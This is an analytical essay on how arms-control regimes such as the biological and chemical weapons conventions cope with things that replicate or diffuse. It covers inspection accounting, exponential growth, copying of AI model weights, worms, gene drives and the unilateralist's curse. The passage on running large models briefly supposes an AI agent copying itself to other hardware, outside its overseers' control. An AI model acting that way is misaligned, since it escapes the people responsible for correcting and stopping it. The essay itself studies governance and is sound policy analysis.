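# Governing dangerous technologies that copy themselves or spread easily: what prevention regimes can and cannot do

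## What prevention regimes do, and the two treaties that test them

A prevention regime is the set of treaties, laws, inspections, supply controls and norms that states use to try to stop anyone from acquiring or using a dangerous technology. The best-known regimes cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These regimes are fairly recent, and older agreements mostly dealt with conduct in war. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) mentions a twelfth-century attempt by the Catholic Church to ban projectile weapons between Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899, which outlawed poison gas, expanding bullets and the dropping of bombs from balloons. Governments did not widely accept that they might also have to control the spread of a technology in peacetime until after 1945, when they faced nuclear weapons.

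Arms control developed around objects that a government can count, such as missiles, warheads and tonnes of nerve agent. Some dangerous technologies, such as pathogens (disease-causing organisms) and software, are hard to count because pathogens reproduce and anyone with a computer can copy software at almost no cost. A regime for either cannot rely on a full count of the stock for reassurance. Most of what states know about working without such a count comes from two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

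### Five working parts

A prevention regime must define what it bans. A list is enough for purpose-built weapons, but much of chemistry and biology is dual-use, meaning the same material or equipment serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. A list of banned substances would either close vaccine plants or miss newly invented substances. Treaty drafters avoided this problem with the general purpose criterion, which bans agents according to the purpose for which someone holds them.

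Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. It usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal report of its relevant sites, materials and activities. Inspectors check the declaration through routine inspections, which are scheduled visits to the declared sites. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which a party that suspects another can demand a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. Where the regime controls a material, inspectors can also use material accountancy, which is bookkeeping backed by physical checks. The recorded inputs, outputs and stocks should add up, and any gap needs an explanation.

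Supply control makes the ingredients harder to buy. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, exporting states coordinate their controls on goods useful for chemical weapons through the Australia Group, which also encourages its members to share intelligence. The Proliferation Security Initiative aims to stop transfers of weapons of mass destruction.

Enforcement has to work differently for governments and individuals. A government that cheats may face a complaint to the UN Security Council, or sanctions. An individual faces criminal law, if the country has a law that covers the offence. According to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against private actors who make, acquire or use nuclear,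 chemical or biological weapons. National laws can come years after a treaty. The United States passed its criminal statute on biological weapons only in 1989, fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force.

The remaining part is a norm, the shared view that respectable states and scientists do not do this kind of work. It has no budget or staff, and its effect is hard to measure. Trager argues that the norm matters even where states have broken the rules. He observes that only one state, Syria, had in recent years claimed to possess biological weapons, and that a scientist could not admit to working on them. He thinks the treaties have probably greatly reduced the influence of these weapons on world affairs, despite a very large Soviet violation, but he concedes that nobody can be certain what states would have built without the ban. Norms can also weaken. In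 the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, of November 2026, Britain described the norm against chemical weapons as under more pressure than at any time since states signed the treaty.

### Replicating and diffusing

People discussing dangerous technology often confuse self-replication with diffusion, though either can occur without the other. A technology is self-replicating if it can make more of itself from ordinary inputs, so that a small amount can become a large one. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors as knowledge, tools or copies become cheaper and easier to get.

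Pathogens are a technology that both copies itself and spreads easily. Bacteria multiply in a flask of nutrient broth, and a contagious virus keeps multiplying in its victims after someone releases it. The methods for growing and altering microbes spread through journals, training courses and cheaper equipment. However, a pathogen that copies itself is not always widely available. Smallpox virus replicates readily, but now that the disease has been eradicated, only two laboratories in the world officially hold it.

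Most chemical weapons can spread but cannot copy themselves. Recipes and engineers can travel, but each new batch of nerve agent needs a fresh supply of precursors, the chemicals that react to form it. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, are covered by both conventions and fall in between, because the poison does not multiply but the organism that makes it does.

Software replicates in a looser sense than a bacterium does, because a computer does the copying, generally on a person's instruction, although a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further instruction. Artificial intelligence models can be copied like other software. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Trager makes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets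 without a human operator. Building a swarm of drones may take the resources of a large actor, but the software that steers them spreads easily by copying. He thinks regimes able to punish could still greatly reduce the spread of both the drones and the software.

Tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology even when its instructions can be copied. It is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, and much laboratory and engineering work depends on it. A novice with a complete protocol may produce nothing.

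Nuclear weapons are the usual contrast to technologies that copy themselves or spread easily. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. U-235, the uranium isotope that a bomb requires, is rare in nature and hard to separate from the rest, and plutonium has to be made from common uranium in a reactor. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, retells how the physicist Niels Bohr doubted in 1939 that anyone could make enough U-235 without turning the United States into "one huge factory". When Bohr visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1943, he admitted that he had overlooked plutonium. He had been right, however, about the scale of the industrial effort.

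That scale makes the nuclear case tractable for inspectors. General knowledge of how a bomb works has spread much further than the material has. A state that wants to cheat must hide a large plant or divert material that has already been weighed. Material accountancy therefore gives inspectors a chance of noticing before a breakout, which is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a usable prohibited capability. Bohr's mistake about plutonium is a reason for some caution even here, since a material can seem scarce when people have overlooked a way to produce it.

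### Where the general worry comes from

The idea that a class of technologies might lack any such bottleneck owes much to early writing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that build copies of themselves. In a passage that Howard quotes, he wrote that devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, but a replicator could start from "a single speck made of ordinary elements".

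Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to genetics and robotics in an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely held information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had also tended to need large-scale activity. Joy expected the newer technologies to put mass destruction within reach of small groups with the right knowledge. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of other nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought the shield might itself attack the biosphere. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research altogether.

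Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, responded to this worry by sketching two versions of an "inner space" treaty for diplomats. One borrowed from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and would have permitted peaceful nanotechnology under restraint. The other would have banned nanotechnological engineering outright. He admitted that he did not know how inspectors under the permissive version would tell defensive military work from offensive, or how they would look inside commercial laboratories without exposing trade secrets. He also worried that nobody knows quite what to control until a technology takes shape, and that by then it may be too late.

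Nobody has built Drexler's replicator. Gary Stix of *Scientific American*, whom Howard quotes, complained that talk of runaway nanorobots diverted attention from the real danger, chemical and biological weapons. Howard thought this complaint parodied Joy's argument. Still, Stix was right about where to look for evidence, and Howard remarked that the problems he foresaw were already hampering efforts to strengthen the chemical and biological treaties.

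### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to UNODA, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I, the parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means disease-preventing). The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

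That list of forbidden acts does not include use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, though it left states free to possess them. The convention bars states from ever acquiring such weapons, which leaves them none to use, and UNODA describes it as "effectively" prohibiting use as well. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* treats the protocol as part of the wider biological regime.

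The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also requires them to destroy their existing chemical weapons, their production facilities and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another party's territory (full English text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry).

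Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains its general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

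Under this rule, chlorine is permitted for disinfecting water at a waterworks, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists. Those lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification and do not limit the ban. Similarly, police may use tear gas against a riot at home, but Article I forbids using it as a method of warfare, which Britain accuses Russia of doing in Ukraine.

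Both criteria also refer to quantity, and the two treaties start to differ here. The chemical convention sets numerical limits in some of its definitions. For instance, a plant that could make less than one tonne a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. Such a threshold is meaningful for a nerve agent but much less so for a pathogen that regrows overnight, and the biological convention sets none. Compliance then often depends on a judgement of intent, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology in 2002.

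Both treaties have close to universal membership. UNODA counted 189 parties to the biological convention in April 2026 (SIPRI gives 190). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, counts 193 parties to the chemical convention, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) gave the same number in November 2026. The OPCW (2025) reported that Israel has signed but not ratified, and that North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt and Israel are the only two states that belong to neither treaty, though each has signed one of them.

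The institutions behind the treaties are far less alike. The chemical convention has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with an annual budget of €83 million. The biological convention has a support unit in Geneva and no inspectors. As an indication of its scale, UNODA estimates that Israel would owe $11,922 if it joined, and Chad $64. Parties to the biological convention have agreed to exchange information every year, and a party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025). *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* dismissed the Security Council route as politically unworkable.

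Member states have been trying to fill the gap through a working group set up in 2022. It has compliance and verification on its agenda, and it scheduled its last session for December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so a few unwilling delegations can hold up the rest.

A treaty body can have inspectors but lack the money to deploy them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget that November, largely because of missing American payments. *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that the OPCW's director-general planned to pause operational activities in December, including deployments to Syria. By October,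 the United States had reportedly paid a fifth of its €17 million share.

Trager argues that the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not because states saw chemical weapons as more effective on the battlefield, and therefore cared more about catching cheats. The feasibility of inspection surely mattered too. He adds that both bans were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons available. If he is right, comparing the two treaties is useful but cannot isolate the effect of inspection, because the weapons also differ in how much armies wanted them and in whether they replicate.

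Even so, no other pair of cases comes closer to the questions that self-replicating and easily copied technologies raise. What can a regime verify when counting the stock reveals little? How many actors must it stop as tools get cheaper, and how much can inspectors examine before states refuse them entry? Did the ban without inspectors achieve less than the ban with them? Can a regime that makes attacks rarer also make rivals more suspicious of one another? If prevention only delays the danger, what should governments do with the time they gain? Some of the answers may carry over to AI models whose weights anyone can copy, but not all will.

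## Why limits on quantity fail for things that copy themselves

Counting works for nuclear material because a kilogram of plutonium in a locked store is still very nearly a kilogram a year later. Material accountancy depends on this stability in quantity, which microbes and computer files do not have.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, is the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The operator of a plant measures all the nuclear material in an area at the start of an accounting period, then records everything that enters and leaves. Opening stock plus inputs minus outputs gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At the end of the period the operator measures what is actually there, and inspectors check the result. They call any difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. DOE's *Material Unaccounted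 For*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should end with 90 kg. If the operator finds only 82 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg.

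The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium.

Even accounts of nuclear material rarely balance exactly. Where the material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plants that handle powders and solutions always show some gap, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks in the equipment. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If such a plant handles 800 kg in a period, one standard deviation of the error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA's 2001 glossary used a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss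 and a false alarm rate of one in twenty. By those standards, a single balance can reliably reveal a loss only if it is at least about 2.9 standard deviations, or 23 kg. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

Inspectors must also notice a loss in time to act. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, while starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The IAEA's 2001 glossary based its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a sudden diversion, on estimates like these. The goal was one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needed further enrichment or irradiation. These goals match the estimates only loosely, since one month is longer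 than the seven to ten days needed to convert plutonium metal. Full balances are even less frequent. The accounting period is a year in most cases, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, so the agency carries out interim inspections in between.

### Adding growth to the balance

Suppose the material in the store can multiply. The equation then needs a growth term, G, for whatever the stock gained by itself during the period:

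MUF = (PB + X − Y + G) − PE

Nuclear accounts already include a similar term, because reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. But that amount depends on how much power the reactor produced, so inspectors can work it out from operating records. A culture's growth depends on what the operator decided to do with it that week. An operator who secretly removes an amount D can let the remainder grow by D before the closing measurement, so that the stock matches the books and MUF is zero. The operator can also correct a surplus by killing part of the culture, which makes G negative. Because the operator controls G, the books can balance no matter how much was diverted.

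Tracking the nutrients that organisms grow on, rather than the organisms themselves, would also be difficult. Tucker writes in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Their Relevance* that growth media are widely available and that no feedstock is used only to make biological weapons. Inspectors would have to track ordinary laboratory and industrial supplies around the world, and nearly all the activity they recorded would be legitimate.

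The next question is how fast a permitted seed could become a prohibited amount. If a stock doubles every T hours, then after t hours:

amount = seed × 2^(t/T)

Setting the amount equal to the target and solving for t gives:

t = T × log2(target / seed)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each doubling takes an hour, the seed grows a thousandfold in about ten hours and a millionfold in only about twenty.

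If inspections are a year, or 8,760 hours, apart, a cheat could start a ten-hour run the evening after the inspectors leave, finish by morning and have the rest of the year to move the product. Even the one-month timeliness goal for plutonium allows about 730 hours. To match a ten-hour run, inspectors would have to come more than twice a day.

A stricter limit barely helps. Cutting the permitted seed to a tenth of its size delays a cheat by log2(10) doublings, or 3.3 hours in this example. A cheat who starts with less nuclear or chemical material has to get the whole difference from somewhere else, but a stock that copies itself makes up the difference if the cheat waits a little longer.

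The formula gives the shortest possible time, because real growth slows as food runs out and the container fills. But even at one doubling a day, a thousandfold increase would take only ten days. The limit set by the container is more useful to an inspector, because it is a reason to check how much a site could produce rather than how much it holds.

### Tonnes and kilograms

Chemical weapons are much closer to the nuclear case. Tucker wrote his comparison soon after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, to help diplomats who wanted to borrow its inspection methods for the biological treaty. He estimated that a militarily significant quantity of chemical agent is 80 to 1,000 tonnes. The volume of precursors needed rises in direct proportion to the amount of agent produced. A state must also store the agent in bulk or make a large amount shortly before use.

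Tucker put the significant quantity of a biological agent at kilograms to tens of kilograms, which a producer could grow from a small seed culture. A state could make that amount in days or weeks when it needed it, so it would not have to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find. He concluded that absolute limits on how much a country or facility may possess were not technically feasible.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on science, had already reached much the same view in *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, a chapter in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The chapter estimated that it would take hundreds or thousands of tons of chemical agent to cause casualties comparable to those from a few kilograms of biological agent. It added that exponential growth would let a small, hidden facility produce a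 militarily significant quantity in days. The quantities are rough and depend on assumptions about weather and delivery, but the gap between them is at least around a thousandfold, which leaves plenty of room for error.

Material accountancy fails altogether when the holder can replace whatever is missing. Small quantities only make it harder, because inspectors need more accurate scales and the material can be hidden in smaller places. Plutonium also matters in kilogram quantities, and inspectors can account for it, if imperfectly. They could in principle account for a sealed vial of toxin too, however potent, because the toxin cannot make more of itself.

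Diplomats argued over quantity limits in the 1990s while trying to write a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains a draft article on thresholds, all of it still in the square brackets that mark disputed text. The article proposed two limits for each listed agent. A facility that exceeded the lower limit would have to declare this each year, and no facility could exceed the upper limit.

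Some delegations objected that nobody can define a peaceful quantity without knowing what the agent is for, and that even a small amount could breach the convention if the purpose was hostile. They also worried that a state could use an allowance for defensive work to hide offensive work. They argued that because microorganisms replicate, a threshold "could be exceeded within a matter of hours" even if the stock started at or below it. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, quotes that line and concludes that thresholds would be hard to develop and would do little to build confidence.

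The line records the view of some delegations, not an agreed finding. Others in the BWC Ad Hoc Group called thresholds essential for effective verification and pointed out that the group's own mandate mentioned them. One proposal tried to deal with growth by limiting the total a facility had received or produced over the previous year, as well as the amount it currently held. An annual total would catch a site that grew and shipped batch after batch while keeping little in stock. But the total would come from the facility's own production records, and inspectors could not measure batches that had already been shipped. The case against thresholds is stronger, at least where their purpose is to detect deliberate cheating. A threshold could still help decide which sites have to file a declaration.

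### Copying a file

With software, the problem is duplication rather than growth. An AI model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A one-gigabit link carries a billion bits a second, so it could copy the model in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours.

Material accounting can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is then 8 kg short. It can't detect the copying of a file, because the original stays where it was. The opening and closing stocks are both one file, and nothing has officially come in or gone out, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero even though the thief has a copy. Inspectors could confirm every day that the file was in its place and still not learn whether anyone else had it.

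Copies of a file multiply like bacteria in a culture. If everyone who holds the file passes it to one new person every 2.2 hours, the number of holders doubles in that time, and ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024 in about 22 hours. The number of copies matters less than it does with a pathogen, however. If an attack needs trillions of bacteria, a thousand pose little threat, but a single working copy of a program may be all an attacker wants. In that case, a limit that allows even one copy does not constrain the attacker.

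The owner of a file has one advantage over the owner of a biological culture, because a large transfer takes up network capacity. Eight trillion bits leaving a building in an afternoon should attract attention, and capping outgoing traffic at a hundredth of the link's speed stretches the transfer from 2.2 hours to about nine days. This helps only before a copy gets out, and a thief who takes a storage drive avoids the network entirely. Once a copy is out, disarmament by destruction no longer makes sense. Inspectors who watch a state burn a tonne of nerve agent know that the tonne is gone, but watching it erase a disk doesn't tell them whether other copies of the file remain.

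### When nobody can call it back

Unlike a stolen file, which usually goes only where somebody sends it, some things keep spreading on their own after release, and even the person who released them loses control of them.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that broke into computers on the early internet and copied itself from one to the next. He did not mean it to do damage. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by making their machines falsely report that they had one. That was far too often, and the extra copies slowed machines to a halt. A common estimate, which is only a guess, is that the Morris worm reached 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet. When Morris realised what was happening, he and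 a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. System administrators eventually got rid of the worm by cleaning and repairing their own machines.

An engineered gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene carried on one chromosome of the pair. In the simplest model, where the drive always copies successfully and does not harm its carriers, its share of the gene pool roughly doubles each generation while it is rare. Starting from one copy in a thousand, it passes half after about ten generations, which is less than a year for an insect that breeds every few weeks. Researchers have proposed drives that fade out after some generations, which may well be safer but must be designed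 that way before release. They have also proposed second drives that would overwrite the first, but these require another release and would not restore the original population exactly.

Transmissible vaccines apply the same idea to protection. They are live viruses meant to pass from vaccinated animals to others, which would be useful for wildlife that nobody can catch and inject. Spanish researchers tested one in rabbits on a small island around 2000, and it spread to some unvaccinated rabbits. The worry is that a virus keeps mutating as it spreads. The oral polio vaccine, a weakened live virus, can pass from a vaccinated child to other people. In places where few people are immune, it has occasionally regained the ability to paralyse and started outbreaks. Even a perfect record of the original doses would not describe the virus circulating later.

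NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits gene drives used for hostile purposes, since they rely on biological agents and the treaty's ban depends on purpose. But a legal finding after release does not undo the release, whereas detecting diverted plutonium can still lead to its recovery. When something spreads unaided, a regime that acts late can punish those responsible and perhaps deter others, but doctors, ecologists or system administrators have to deal with the damage.

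Most of this applies only to contagious agents. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) corrects the widespread belief that earlier biological weapons would probably have caused contagion far beyond the people attacked. Some of the agents once stockpiled replicate in the production vessel and in the victim but hardly pass from person to person.

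### Growth is not yet a weapon

A vessel full of microbes is still far from a working weapon, and the remaining steps are harder to hide than growth. Meselson and his co-authors thought people often underestimated the work involved. They wrote that developing and producing reliable weapons from infectious agents, including the devices to disperse the agent and the means of delivery, would be "a major undertaking". They described an American plant that operated before the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. Together with the plant that filled its munitions, it needed two million gallons of water a day, 70,000 pounds of steam an hour, five megawatts of electricity and an initial staff of 858. A site that large can be noticed without measuring how much agent it holds.

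Testing can also reveal a programme. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that satellites or other technical means might detect field trials and troop exercises, though a state could hold trials at night or pass them off as legitimate work. Tucker thought that certain processing equipment and aerosol test chambers might also be signs. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that most microbes grown for peaceful purposes had no military use, and that few places made the ones that did. An inspector who found one of those organisms somewhere unexpected would therefore have reason to ask about it, whatever the amount.

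So the objection is right, but it supports a different kind of verification, which involves finding suspicious activity and establishing its purpose. The objection is also strongest when applied to a state that wants a dependable arsenal. The American plant was large because an army wanted large quantities of weapons that worked predictably. Meselson and colleagues accepted that cruder weapons would take much less effort and were within reach of many nations, and even of dissident groups. Such groups might fail because they lacked tacit knowledge, but their attempts would leave far smaller traces.

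Running a very large AI model at scale takes specialised chips and a good deal of electricity, whether someone has stolen its weights or an AI agent has copied itself elsewhere. Unlike copies of software, chips have to be manufactured and shipped, so a regime could try to count them. Counting chips works only for software that needs unusual amounts of computing power. A small program runs on any laptop, and the Morris worm ran on the computers it attacked.

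## How diffusion multiplies the actors who must be stopped

As copies, tools and training spread, more people become able to do serious harm, and a prevention regime has to stop every one of them. Suppose that n actors could each cause a disaster, and that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. One actor stays harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n of them stay harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is what remains:

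yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, each actor's yearly chance of causing a disaster, is one in a thousand, ten actors produce a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, a hundred produce 9.5 per cent and a thousand produce 63 per cent. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. It flattens later only because it is the chance of at least one disaster, so a year with three counts the same as a year with one. To bring the risk from a thousand actors down to 1 per cent, a regime would have to cut p to about one in 100,000.

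Real actors are neither identical nor independent. Newcomers may be much less capable than earlier actors, and then simply counting actors overstates the danger. If ten actors have a p of one in 1,000 and another 990 have a p of one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent, so a hundredfold increase in actors has only doubled it. But a single reckless actor with a p of one in ten brings the risk to at least 10 per cent, however careful everyone else is.

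When actors' chances of causing a disaster rise and fall together, disasters are concentrated in fewer years. An attack might be feasible only one year in ten, perhaps because a new technique has appeared and nobody has a defence yet. If each of a thousand actors has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster in such a year, the average p is still one in a thousand. The chance of any disaster in a randomly chosen year drops from 63 per cent, the figure for independent actors, to 10 per cent, but a year in which the attack is feasible brings ten disasters on average.

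Nobody knows p, the chance that a given actor causes a disaster in a given year. If a thousand actors each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, they would cause about one disaster a year, and nothing like that has happened. Participants in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), a Swiss study, pointed out that many of the tools of molecular biology had existed for years and that they knew of only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. Either few people are both able and willing to cause a disaster, or each of them is very unlikely to succeed. This record is less reassuring about a future with better tools.

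### When the most optimistic actor decides

An actor does not need to be malicious to cause harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Several agents can each take some action. All of them want the common good, and each acts if she judges that the benefits exceed the harm. Because their judgements differ and any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

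In their model, the action has a true value V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. An agent wrongly goes ahead when her error is large enough to make a harmful action look good, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as before, but p is now the probability of an honest misjudgement. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one does is about half with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty.

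Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents become more reluctant to act alone. They can pool their evidence if sharing it is safe. An agent who cannot consult the others can estimate the action's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act if her estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four.

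The model assumes that agents err independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken study, they will tend to go wrong together, and adding more agents makes less difference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity itself, emphasizing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support it. The objection is strongest where people can undo a mistake, and much weaker where the thing released reproduces.

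The same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block an action. A treaty that every signatory must ratify depends on the most pessimistic signatory, and a body that decides by consensus, such as the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, depends on its most pessimistic member. A joint response therefore becomes less likely as more governments have to agree to it, even though diffusion can make harmful acts more likely.

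### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

If diffusion mostly adds weak actors, the added risk depends on whether their numbers make up for their weakness. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model of this question for biological attacks and accidents in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of steps, from forming an intention to releasing an agent. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so it is very low for weak actors and climbs steeply for those of middling power. Power is distributed by a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

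Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological event did occur, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. An actor must pass every step in a chain to succeed, so the chances of passing each step multiply. In an invented example, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance of passing any step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance. If everyone tries a six-step chain, about five strong actors are expected to succeed, compared with 0.1 weak actors. With three steps, the expected numbers are about seven strong actors and 100 weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson also found that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits who succeeds the most.

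Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks that weak actors hardly matter because realistic testing is so much harder than every other step. (He says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger, which is not what their abstract reports.) To cause a global catastrophe, he argues, an engineered organism would have to be new to its victims' doctors and able to spread widely. Its spread depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings it meets, so nobody can calculate it from the genes alone. A developer would need slow, expensive tests under realistic conditions, which Montague considers at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. He would have governments use intelligence to look for the large programmes that such testing requires, and worry less about controlling everyone's access to biotechnology.

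His argument is theoretical, and he presents it as a substitute for data that do not exist. It covers only new agents with global reach, so it does not rule out attacks that kill hundreds or thousands. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was hard to use, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. The disagreement is largely about whether new technology will make the hardest step easier or only the steps around it.

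### How capabilities reach more people

Publication is the easiest way for dangerous knowledge to spread. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and printed it because they believed that secrecy was keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny. In biology, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that information is replacing materials as the main security concern. Its cases include research on mousepox and on H5N1 bird flu, where scientists had to decide how much to publish about making a virus more dangerous.

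Falling prices let more people try and let each of them make more attempts. Someone who can afford fifty experiments instead of one can learn from mistakes. Reading a human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, predicted that companies would turn the reagents and tools of synthetic biology into kits that amateurs could buy. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes his prediction as part of the "myth" that a do-it-yourself biology movement would equip terrorists.

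Services replace skill more directly. A laboratory can order DNA from one company and pay another to check the result, so its staff don't have to learn either technique. Automated laboratories may go further. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (2025) notes that, until recently, research depended on human professionals who were trained in safety and responsible for their actions. In the chain model, a service that takes over a whole step matters most if that step was the one stopping people.

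People carry knowledge that publications leave out. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their experience abroad. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development* examines a former production plant in Kazakhstan and concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon. The people who had worked there had the missing skills, so a government that wanted those skills would do better to hire a few of the staff than to steal the manuals.

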